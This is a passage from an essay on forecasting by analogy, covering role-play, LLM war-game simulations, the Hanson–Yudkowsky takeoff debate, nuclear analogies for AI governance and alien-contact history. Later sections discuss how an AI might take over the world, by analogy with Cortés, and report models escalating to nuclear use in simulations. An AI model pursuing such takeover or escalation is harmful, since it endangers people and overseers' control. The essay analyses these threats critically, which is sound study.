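Some critics of the 2002 study suggested that Green had chosen conflicts that didn't suit game theory, so he added three of the kinds that game theorists had analyzed in their published work. Game theorists' accuracy was 39% on these, compared with 26% on the earlier five, which gives the critics some support. But role-players scored 63% on the same three. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the task did no better than the rest.

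Green also accepts that there is no evidence that any participant built a formal model. The study tested the judgment of people who know game theory rather than the theory's own predictions. Even a correct model may give only probabilities, as it does when players have to randomize.

Critics also worried that researchers might pick conflicts with surprising endings, which would make unaided forecasters look bad. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) compared conflicts that people had found easy to predict with ones they had found hard. Role-play reduced the error by about half in both groups. This makes the bias less likely, although Armstrong had only six conflicts to divide. He also dropped one of the six, the only one where game theorists had beaten the role-players. In that conflict, a drug company's directors decided whether to keep selling a harmful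 drug, and Armstrong excluded it because no one in the role-play represented the consumers.

Role-play's lead is large and appears in all eight conflicts, so it is probably not due to chance. But the evidence comes mostly from two researchers who favor the method, and Armstrong had arranged for the journal to accept Green's first paper if he answered the reviewers' concerns. In all but two conflicts, Green compiled the list of possible outcomes after the conflict had ended. A real forecaster has to write that list before the outcome is known and may leave out the right answer.

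### Why might acting out a conflict work?

*Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) tested whether role-players forecast better simply because they consider the other side's point of view. Students and naval postgraduates imagined themselves in the place of each party in nine conflicts. The students were right 33% of the time and the postgraduates 31%, with chance again at 28%. When groups of participants each acted as one of the parties, accuracy was 60%.

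Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, suggests that role-playing improves forecasts because the players interact. A negotiation is a series of offers and reactions, and someone thinking about it alone has to guess every step. If an observer predicts each reaction correctly 80% of the time, the chance of getting five in a row right is only 33%. Role-players don't have to predict the reactions because they react to each other as the negotiation unfolds.

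Role-play can produce results that the players find hard to believe. Before New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, acted out the new market. The behavior in the role-play was so unlike what they thought companies should and would do that they ignored it. One of their managers later told Green that the role-play had been right and that ignoring it had been expensive. American officers also used role-play to test the plan to bomb North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail to achieve its aims and that not bombing would be better, but President Johnson chose limited bombing.

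Role-play helps less when many parties are involved. Armstrong describes mock conventions in which students at Washington and Lee University played delegates from every state to predict presidential nominees. Once opinion polls became available, the students and the polls each picked the right nominee in eight of twelve contests.

The players apparently don't need to resemble the people they represent closely. Armstrong recommends some similarity but found little evidence that it matters, and most of Green's players were students with no experience of the roles. Green also ran two sessions of the nurses' dispute with real union negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half, but both named the actual outcome when he asked how the talks would have ended.

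In these experiments, people play the parts of other people. The organizer needs no theory of how negotiators take offense, save face or tire of arguing, because the players do these things themselves. The method therefore works only for minds enough like the players', and nobody can recruit players with the psychology of an unfamiliar mind. A student asked to play an extraterrestrial would still react like a human, and if ten sessions ended the same way, that might only show that the students were alike.

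### Can language models take the players' place?

Language models have learned from so much human writing that they might reproduce human reactions closely enough to replace the human players in role-play. A forecaster could then run thousands of sessions cheaply. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared simulated players with human security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. When the researchers had a model write out the team's discussion, the simulated players hardly responded to one another, and that interaction seems to be the most important part of role-play.

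More recent models have had similar trouble. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and choices as students who had played governments and other organizations in four crisis simulations. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round, after the crises had developed further, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time. But a second group of students might also have disagreed with the first, so the best achievable agreement may be well below 100%.

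*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 war game in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters. When Norway tried to inspect it, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and staged media footage of the incident. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia recognized this mixture of pressure and deniability. But they found the model too logical and measured, and it never made a direct nuclear threat. Wolfe attributes this partly to the instructions, which penalized escalation and described Russia's institutions without giving Putin a personality.

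Other models have behaved very differently in other games. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another or against copies of themselves. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report that at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They argue that such games provide data about language models, not people. The models may have escalated so often because published writing on nuclear strategy covers making threats much more than backing down. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check the results against a real one.

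The choice of model also seems to matter more than the choice of human players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which one model escalated far more than another and models were most aggressive when playing the United States. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends games between models for exploring theories and generating hypotheses, but says they can't replace human experiments.

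A few researchers have compared simulations with real events. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that models are poor at learning how a situation will develop when several actors' choices interact. On the prediction market Polymarket, specially trained models forecast prices 24 hours ahead more accurately in one step than by simulating the changes in between. By contrast, acting out the steps helped Green's students.

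Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, found much the same when they asked models which groups would gain or lose from 153 AI policies. They scored the answers against assessments that another model had extracted from expert analyses. All three models they compared did better when a single prompt covered every group than when a separate simulated agent represented each one. Letting the agents talk to each other did not consistently improve the results. In another test, agents adopted a proposed action 36% of the time after hearing a partner's full argument for it, but 41% of the time when the researchers listed it as an option. The three models are much less capable than the best current ones, so these results may not hold for newer systems.

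Le and colleagues also asked models to predict whether each of 99 bills would pass, and scored them by averaging their accuracy on bills that passed and their accuracy on bills that failed. A rule that considered only whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, while a model that read the bill's text scored 0.80. Adding earlier events related to the bill raised the model's score to 0.89.

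In eight of nine settings, sixteen past cases with known answers also improved the models' predictions of who would gain or lose. Detailed profiles of each group's activities and interests helped less reliably, and lowered one model's score from 0.61 to 0.45. When Le and colleagues added the past cases to those profiles, the score rose to 0.72.

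## When does an analogy from human history stop applying to a different kind of mind?

Officials who compared Vietnam with Korea could list many similarities, but such a list doesn't show which ones matter. Philosophers have tried to explain when a similarity supports a prediction, and their answer helps show when a different kind of mind makes an analogy fail.

### What makes an analogy sound?

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Susan Stebbing found this argument suggestive because its conclusion was so modest, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about what else might affect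 whether a planet is inhabited.

Counting similarities can't settle such disputes. The encyclopedia cites an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who noticed that "has the same color as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but nobody should conclude that lines of the same length do.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good scientific analogy. The source case and the target must share observable features. In the source case, those features must be causally connected to the predicted feature. Finally, no known difference between the cases can remove something essential to that connection. Reid's argument does poorly on the last condition if the target is Mars. Sunlight helps sustain life on Earth, but so do plentiful liquid water and a thick atmosphere, which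 Mars lacks. Finding more similarities between the planets would not make up for that.

Hesse's conditions may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, such as color, a crooked path and the power to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted electricity, so he suggested that it would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties to this one. He still called for an experiment rather than relying on the likeness alone.

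Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, proposed a looser version in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). The connection may be causal, statistical or logical, but whoever makes the argument must state it, and there must be no strong reason to think it fails in the target. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* criticizes Bartha's criteria for still depending on ambiguous words such as "essential" and "relevant". The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule could remove this vagueness, because the facts of each case determine whether an analogy holds. A forecaster therefore has to know something about how the source case worked.

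In human history, one event often leads to another through somebody's decisions. People cite Munich to show that concessions encourage an aggressor, but the concession at Munich encouraged Hitler because he took it as a sign of weakness. Applying the lesson to a different kind of mind requires a reason to think that mind would interpret a concession the same way.

### Hanson's forecast from economic growth

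The economist Robin Hanson has used human history to forecast what would happen if machines became as intelligent as people. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, divides the past into long eras of roughly steady growth with sudden jumps between them. During the hunting era, the human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million in roughly two million years, doubling about every 230,000 years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, and the modern world economy doubles about every 15 years.

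*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) also considers an earlier era, when the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed compared with previous era | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | Unknown | 16 |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | About 150 times | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
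| Industry | 15 years | About 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

If the next jump also makes growth 60 to 250 times as fast, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's article gives a shorter range, a week to a month, which better fits his 1998 model. That model put industry's underlying doubling time at 6.3 years because the world was still partway through the transition from farming. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives 9 and 38 days.

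Hanson also used the number of doublings in past eras to estimate when the next jump might come. If the industrial era lasts for about as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the jump is already overdue. If it lasts for as many as the brain era did, the jump should come by around 2075.

Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause of a jump in economic growth. In rich countries, about two thirds of income goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human labor would affect the whole economy. Companies could also build such machines much faster than people can raise and train new workers. This gave Hanson a causal argument that growth would speed up, but he took the size of the jump from history.

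That history contains very few jumps. Hanson calls the eras before hunting "very speculative", which leaves only the jumps to farming and to industry. Even if the next jump comes from the same process as those two, its size has only a one in three chance of falling between theirs, because any of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. If we also count the jump from brains to hunting, the chance of falling within the known range rises to one in two. Hanson's 1998 paper uses 54 estimates of world output, but most of them only help measure growth within an era.

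The same data fit other patterns. Hanson's preferred model has an average error of 1.7% and implies that the economy will next double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Another of his models has an average error of 1.8% and implies a doubling time of 2.6 weeks to four years. When he fitted both models to the data up to 1900, the second predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold.

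*Hyperbolic growth* describes history as continuing acceleration and suggests that doubling times might shrink from 20 years to 10, 5, 2 and then 1. Hanson tested a simple curve of this kind. It fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%, and predicted infinite output in 2004.

### When the causes change

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about such forecasts in 2008. ("Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving itself.) Yudkowsky mainly objects to assuming that a pattern will continue after the causes that produced it have changed.

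His example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Suppose this power doubles every two years because each doubling takes human engineers two years of thought. Now suppose AI engineers take over, starting at human speed and always running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years however many doublings there are. The old trend would have produced two doublings in that time.

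No real industry could keep this up, because factories and experiments take time and physics sets limits. Yudkowsky claims only that progress should speed up if the engineers think a million times faster, and he declines to say by how much.

Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of problem. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they know precisely how each part behaves. For predicting how long it will take to write a textbook or finish holiday shopping, the outside view works better, because the same sorts of delays affect each new case. When something new changes the underlying causes, Yudkowsky thinks neither method works and the best option is the "weak inside view", in which the forecaster reasons about the causes but draws only rough conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favors one side.

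Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't think of a historical case that had tested this method against simple extrapolation, but there is one in economics. In the 1960s, many economists believed that governments could keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions for decades. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that this worked only while workers and companies didn't expect the inflation, so the pattern would break down if governments relied on it. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together. Friedman and Phelps had predicted the direction of the change by thinking about its causes.

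### Can we trust an untested theory of the causes?

Other causal arguments have failed badly. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that the world's population was outgrowing its food supply and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Far fewer did, partly because crop yields kept rising.

Hanson thinks people invent new theories much too easily. He argues we should test a theory on familiar cases, where we have plenty of data, before applying it to something remote. He relies on the theory of economic growth because researchers have spent decades testing it. He also denies that his forecast rests on a superficial likeness. Every comparison ignores some details, and the question determines which ones we can ignore. To decide whether a hammer is dangerous in a thunderstorm, for example, we need to know whether it conducts electricity but not what it costs.

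One of Hanson's examples is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better tools, which would help them build still better ones. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, though someone who believed in rapid self-improvement might have expected it to race ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools didn't feed back into themselves strongly enough, because they left their users' brains unchanged, whereas an AI could improve the system doing the improving.

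Yudkowsky also points out that testing a theory on familiar cases can't always show whether it will work elsewhere. The record of Moore's law fits separate theories in which progress depends on the passage of time, on investment, or on researchers' effort. These theories make different predictions about what happens if computers start doing the research, but no past data could show which is right, because humans have always done the research.

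Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers treats labor as a single quantity that combines the number of workers with their speed. Yudkowsky objects that a hundred times as many people can't do what the original group could do in a hundred times as long. So Hanson's model also assumes that number and speed are interchangeable, which matters little in ordinary economies but could matter a great deal in one with machine workers.

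Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer than they sounded on whether the growth pattern would continue. Hanson thought there was a 25% to 50% chance that it would not continue roughly as before. They disagreed more about whether a single AI might suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson expected the first machines with human-level intelligence to be software copies of scanned human brains, and he understood Yudkowsky to expect hand-coded programs. Today's leading AI systems are instead neural networks that learn from vast amounts of data, much of it human writing.

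### Which past cases belong in the reference class?

Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* uses an argument from Plato to show how reference classes can go wrong. Plato's Socrates argues that life must follow death just as waking follows sleep, so our souls survive. In the dialogue, a skeptic asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and stays out. Each comparison seems natural to the person making it, and neither can prove the other wrong by calling his own the outside view. They would at least have something to investigate if they argued about what happens inside a living body.

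At the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character Plato makes the good point that people may find it easier to argue about causes and still reach worse answers than a crude comparison would have given them. The skeptic accepts that it is very difficult to reason about how an unfamiliar process works internally.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which events to compare with machine intelligence. Hanson compared it to farming and industry because he was looking for jumps in growth. Yudkowsky thought only the origin of life was on the same scale, because that was when things first began to copy themselves and natural selection could build on earlier successes. He added that nobody could have predicted the origin of life by comparing it to an earlier event. Asking more experts for comparisons, as in structured analogies, wouldn't necessarily help, since they would all be choosing from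 the same history.

Yudkowsky has since suggested checking whether the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. If it does, the forecaster is using an analogy and shouldn't expect it to be as reliable as a true reference class. Kahneman's textbook team had a true reference class because it was much like other textbook teams. Comparing the rise of machine intelligence to the farming and industrial eras is probably an analogy, since people made all the decisions in both eras.

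### Does the forecast depend on motives?

Some of Hanson's forecasts depend more than others on what kind of mind the machines have. His argument that growth would speed up requires only that machines can do most human work and that people can make them quickly and cheaply. It could hold even for machines whose senses or feelings are very different from ours.

Hanson also argues that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate humans. He points out that short people don't plot to murder tall people, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. Wars happen mostly between separate nations and ethnic groups.

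By Hesse's standard, anyone using this analogy needs to explain why short and tall people live in peace. They belong to the same families, can feel sympathy for one another and have similar abilities. Much of this might also be true of the robots Hanson had in mind, which are copies of human brains. For an AI with a different origin, we would need separate evidence that it cared about people or depended on them.

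Yudkowsky argues that very fast minds would have little reason to employ humans, because explaining a task and checking the result would take too much time and effort. To a mind that thought a million times faster than ours, a one-minute wait for a human reply would feel like almost two years. Under the law of comparative advantage, even a less productive worker can have something worth trading, but the law doesn't account for this time and effort. Whether they would outweigh the gains from trade depends on how fast the AI was and what it still needed from people.

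### Is AI like nuclear technology?

People have compared AI with fire, climate change and first contact with aliens, but the comparison with nuclear technology has had more influence on proposals for governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI governance. According to these works, both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could cause harm on a global scale. But private companies lead AI development, AI is changing faster, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has persuaded governments to agree on its dangers.

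The analogy between nuclear weapons and AI has to be closest when it is used to copy a policy. Some researchers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The main reason nuclear inspections work is that a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are physical, radioactive and hard to produce. That reason doesn't apply to AI software, which is much easier to copy and hide.

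Other researchers propose tracking advanced computer chips instead. The analogy is stronger for chips because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. And once someone releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, other people can copy the model without repeating the training.

Hatz argues that critics who list such differences overlook other uses of the analogy. It can provide concepts such as deterrence, which some researchers have adapted into a proposal that states threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. It can also provide warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international body in control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently seeing it as an attempt to preserve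 American dominance. Rivals may likewise reject AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. This lesson depends on how governments react to a rival's advantage, so it could hold even though the technologies are very different.

Differences between the cases can be useful too. Finding out why nuclear inspections wouldn't work for software led some researchers to look at chips. But predicting that a policy will fail requires as much knowledge of causes as predicting that it will succeed.

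The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons can also widen the range of options people consider. In the 1940s, officials and scientists seriously discussed giving up national control of nuclear weapons, which makes similar proposals for AI harder to dismiss as unthinkable, even if AI doesn't closely resemble nuclear technology. But the history doesn't show that such a plan would work, and nobody can check how a different nuclear policy would have turned out.

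Most of these lessons are about how spies, rival governments, inspectors and companies behave. They can still apply to a new technology if the people involved react as before. They are much less useful for predicting how an AI system might react to being controlled, because nuclear history contains no example of a technology that has its own goals or tries to escape containment.

### How well have people forecast AI progress?

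People have also tried to forecast AI from its own past. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd includes his own forecasts among those that were too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

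The biggest surprise was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. But in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

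He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. He should have used a logarithmic scale, on which a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% matches a rise from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

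Todd would have done better if he had extended the recent trend, so his errors don't show that extrapolation fails. But he couldn't tell from past data whether to use the long record or the recent one, which is again the problem of rival reference classes. His causal reasoning has been more accurate than his numerical forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress, including larger training runs and more time for models to reason, would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

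Most of these forecasts cover the same short period and depend on the same few companies. A single surprise about the speed of progress could make many of them wrong at once, so they are weaker evidence about forecasting in general than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Forecasters also did well on some questions. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The jump in growth that Hanson predicted has not yet happened.

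None of this tests predictions about what AI systems want or how they will behave. A test like FrontierMath gives a system a goal and measures how often it succeeds. Two systems that both score 94% might behave very differently if they found a way to cheat or received conflicting instructions. Revenue forecasts are even less informative, because revenue depends largely on what customers will pay for. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would become more capable, but that gives us no reason to think they have underestimated, or overestimated, how far its goals will differ from ours.

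## Do past encounters between human societies tell us how contact with aliens would go?

In a 2010 television documentary, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that a visit from aliens might turn out like Columbus's arrival in the Americas, which went very badly for the people already living there. He imagined aliens who had used up their own planet's resources and were looking for other planets to colonize. According to NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), the anthropologist Ashley Montagu reminded the audience at a 1972 symposium that we had destroyed many peoples who trusted and befriended us. He argued that the way we first met aliens might determine everything that followed.

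The astronomer Carl Sagan thought colonial history was a poor guide to contact with aliens. In *Cosmos* (1980), he suggested that we fear aliens partly because we feel guilty about our own violent past. He expected any civilization we met to be much older than ours and to have outgrown such violence, since otherwise it would probably have destroyed itself.

### Would an old civilization be a peaceful one?

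Sagan was probably right about age, provided that some civilizations last a long time. If they typically keep using radio for a million years, only about one in 10,000 will be in its first century of radio, so nearly all the others will be older than ours. It is less clear that they would be peaceful. A civilization that avoids destroying itself can grow old without being kind to strangers. It might even have achieved peace at home by conquering its rivals.

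In *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006), the anthropologist Kathryn Denning questions a related idea of Sagan's, that civilizations pass through a "technological adolescence" in which they are able to destroy themselves. She discusses Guillermo Lemarchand's attempt to measure this stage from trends in population growth, war and the spread of democracy. Lemarchand concluded that ours began after the Second World War and might end after the middle of this century, and inferred that civilizations able to signal between the stars last at least 150 to 200 years on average. Denning objects that adolescence is a stage of human life, and that radio and weapons of mass destruction might not appear together elsewhere. Earth years may also be the wrong unit for beings with different lifespans.

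She also criticizes researchers in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, more broadly. They tend to rely on a single historical episode, whereas an anthropologist would compare many cultures. Some also assume that intelligent beings will naturally develop advanced technology, but human groups with the same mental abilities have taken very different paths. Some groups lived well by hunting and gathering with simple tools until outsiders forced them to change. If one species varies this much, we can learn little from its most technological societies about how another species would develop.

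First meetings between human societies have also varied, so a forecast based on Columbus alone relies on one of the worst outcomes. The French explorer La Pérouse traded fairly peacefully with the Tlingit of Alaska in 1786, and Sagan contrasted their encounter with the conquest of Mexico. The Norse who reached Newfoundland around 1000 soon left, partly because the local people fought them, according to the sagas. American warships pressed Japan to open its ports in 1853, but Japan kept its independence and built a modern army within decades.

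### Why did the Spanish win in Mexico?

Even the conquests are easy to misread. The psychologist Albert Harrison points out that many standard histories flatter leaders and leave out allies, turncoats and luck. In *Encountering extraterrestrial intelligence* (2015), he considers this a serious problem for anyone who uses them to forecast contact with aliens. Denning, in *The History of Contact on Earth* (2010), asks whether such cases are useful data about human behavior or merely rhetoric, and lists the meeting of the Aztecs and the Spanish among the commonly misunderstood examples.

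According to Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec island capital of more than 200,000 people, and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 the inhabitants rebelled, and the Spanish fled with heavy losses. When Cortés launched his final attack in May 1521, he had between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies and about 1,000 Spanish troops, who made up only about 1% of the army that took the city.

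Disease helped the Spanish conquer the Aztecs. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and swept through Tenochtitlan after the Spanish had fled, killing the new emperor. It killed many of Cortés's allies too, but most of the Spanish had probably survived it as children and were immune. The Spanish could carry smallpox to the Aztecs because they belonged to the same species but had grown up among different germs. Aliens would probably not share our diseases, so they would be unlikely to infect us by accident, as the Spanish did the Aztecs, though they might deliberately design a disease to kill us.

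Cortés found allies in Mexico because many peoples resented Aztec rule, and the city of Tlaxcala had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. Our world is also divided, so a powerful newcomer might find allies here. But Cortés could exploit the divisions in Mexico only because he and the people he met were human and could talk to each other. He relied on Jerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned a Mayan language, and Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both that language and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Through them he could make threats and promises that local rulers understood, because both sides already had kings, tribute, alliances and hostages.

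Cortés's weapons depended only on unequal power, since a steel sword cuts no matter who holds it. Aliens who could travel between the stars would presumably have a much greater advantage than he had, and might not need allies at all. But better weapons weren't enough in Mexico. The people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spanish out in 1520, even though the Spanish had steel, horses and cannons.

None of these causes explains why Cortés attacked. He and his men wanted gold, land, status and other people's labor, and Mexico was a short voyage from the Spanish colony in Cuba. Hawking gave his aliens a similar motive by supposing that they had run out of resources, but the history of Columbus provides no evidence that real aliens would have that motive. Aliens who could reach Earth might find it easier to collect metals and ice from uninhabited worlds. They might also harm us for a reason that no human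 conqueror had. The conquest of Mexico shows how badly a divided society can fare against a stronger one that wants its resources, but it isn't evidence of how likely aliens are to want ours.

### Could an AI do what Cortés did?

Kokotajlo uses the conquest of Mexico and two others to argue that an AI could take over the world without being vastly more powerful than humanity. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor and later ruled through puppets. The Spanish gained complete control over the following decades. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the early 1500s, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

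Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can sometimes conquer large regions quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources and only a modest lead in technology and cunning. It can do so even if it starts out knowing little about the place and is seriously divided. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors were better strategists mainly because they had more experience of conquest, and that greater intelligence might make an AI a better strategist too. He imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat everyone else, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

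Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. He responded by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew this caveat after reading three long history books.

The dispute depends partly on how much strength a society loses in an epidemic. Suppose a society has 10,000 times as many people as an invading force, and disease kills 90% of them. The invaders are still outnumbered 1,000 to one, so their victory would be nearly as surprising. But a society that loses its rulers and most of its farmers may lose far more than 90% of its strength, because few people are left to organize a defense or grow food. Before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor, whose sons then fought a civil war. Disease didn't help Afonso, but he captured ports rather than whole empires.

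Kokotajlo may also underestimate the military gap. Horses, metal armor and disciplined infantry had long existed in Europe and Asia but were new to the Aztecs and Incas. A Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages over them, so the Spanish lead in Mexico and Peru was arguably more than modest.

Kokotajlo denies picking his cases for their success, arguing that few conquistadors failed. But some failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the army sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden in 1513. A few successes are enough to show that such conquests are possible, which is Kokotajlo's main claim. To estimate how likely they are, we would have to count the failures too.

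The analogy with the Spanish victory in Mexico is in one respect stronger for AI than for aliens. Cortés knew very little about Mexico, but he already knew a great deal about people, including how they respond to bribes, threats and hostages. An alien might lack this knowledge, but language models have picked up much of it from human writing and can negotiate in our languages.

The comparison between the conquistadors and AI is weaker in other respects. Developers build an AI and can test it, but the Aztecs had not built the Spanish and had no chance to test them before they landed. Unlike the Spanish, an AI would also begin without weapons of its own, and would have to gain control of ours or persuade people to use them on its behalf. The conquistadors arrived wanting wealth and power. We can't learn from them whether an AI would want anything similar, because that depends on how its developers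 train it.

### What if we only receive a signal?

Hawking worried about visitors, but most SETI researchers search for radio signals. Vakoch, in *Astrobiology, History, and Society*, notes that SETI scientists have looked for analogies other than the European voyages because radio contact involves no physical meeting. A signal can't bring soldiers or smallpox, and it may have traveled for hundreds of years, which would make conversation almost impossible.

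Some SETI researchers answered that people have already learned a great deal from one-way messages. After the Roman Empire collapsed in the west, scholars there largely lost the ability to read Greek. Byzantine scholars went on studying the Greek texts, and Muslim scholars translated many of them into Arabic. Translators, many of them Jewish, later put these works into Latin. Aristotle couldn't answer medieval readers' questions, but his work transformed European thought.

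In their chapter of the NASA book, the anthropologist Ben Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley say this comparison makes the task look too easy. The Greeks and their later readers had closely related cultures, and somebody could always read Greek. Finney and Bentley think the ancient Maya are a better comparison.

Explorers from Europe and the United States began to study Maya inscriptions in the early 1800s. Scholars worked out the numbers and the calendar relatively early, but they couldn't read most of the other signs until the second half of the twentieth century. Many believed that each sign stood directly for an idea and had no connection with speech. In 1952 the Russian scholar Yuri Knorozov showed that the signs represented sounds and parts of words, so researchers could use the Mayan languages people still speak to help read the texts. The texts were largely about kings and wars.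 One carving at Copán shows sixteen of the city's rulers, though scholars had thought it showed a congress of astronomers.

A known language seems to be essential for deciphering an unknown one. More than 10,000 funeral inscriptions survive from the Etruscans, who lived in Italy before the rise of Rome. Scholars can sound out the letters, which resemble early Greek ones, but they still can't fully translate the language.

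When Finney presented the Maya case at a conference in 1994, several listeners protested that any truly intelligent species must share our science and mathematics. They had a point, because the Maya carved their monuments for other Maya, whereas aliens who wanted to reach strangers could design a message for them. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal had already designed a logic-based language for this purpose in 1960. Finney and Bentley are willing to assume that we could recognize an alien's numbers and physical constants, but they doubt that this would lead us to understand its history or culture. Early success with Maya numbers held scholars back, because it strengthened their belief that all Maya signs stood for ideas.

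The Maya case is evidence about how people would read an alien message, but not about how clear the message would be. Scholars spent decades finding what they expected to find in the inscriptions, and humans would also be the ones interpreting a message from space.

### How would people react?

History is a better guide to our own reactions than to what aliens would do, because we would still be human. People have several times believed that someone had found alien life. Those cases directly test how we react, even though the beliefs were wrong, because people react to what they believe.

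The historian of science Steven Dick (2018), in *History*, accepts that analogies can't predict the future but thinks they can provide useful guidelines, especially when they draw on an earlier supposed discovery. Harrison reports that Dick also warns against comparisons so broad that they mean nothing, or so specific that people expect the future to match the past exactly.

In 1835 the *New York Sun* reported that the astronomer John Herschel had seen winged people on the moon. Many readers believed it, and the newspaper sold 60,000 copies of the story as a pamphlet. From the 1890s the astronomer Percival Lowell argued that Martians had built canals on their planet. His claim fascinated the public and annoyed many astronomers, but Dick finds no sign that it caused a panic.

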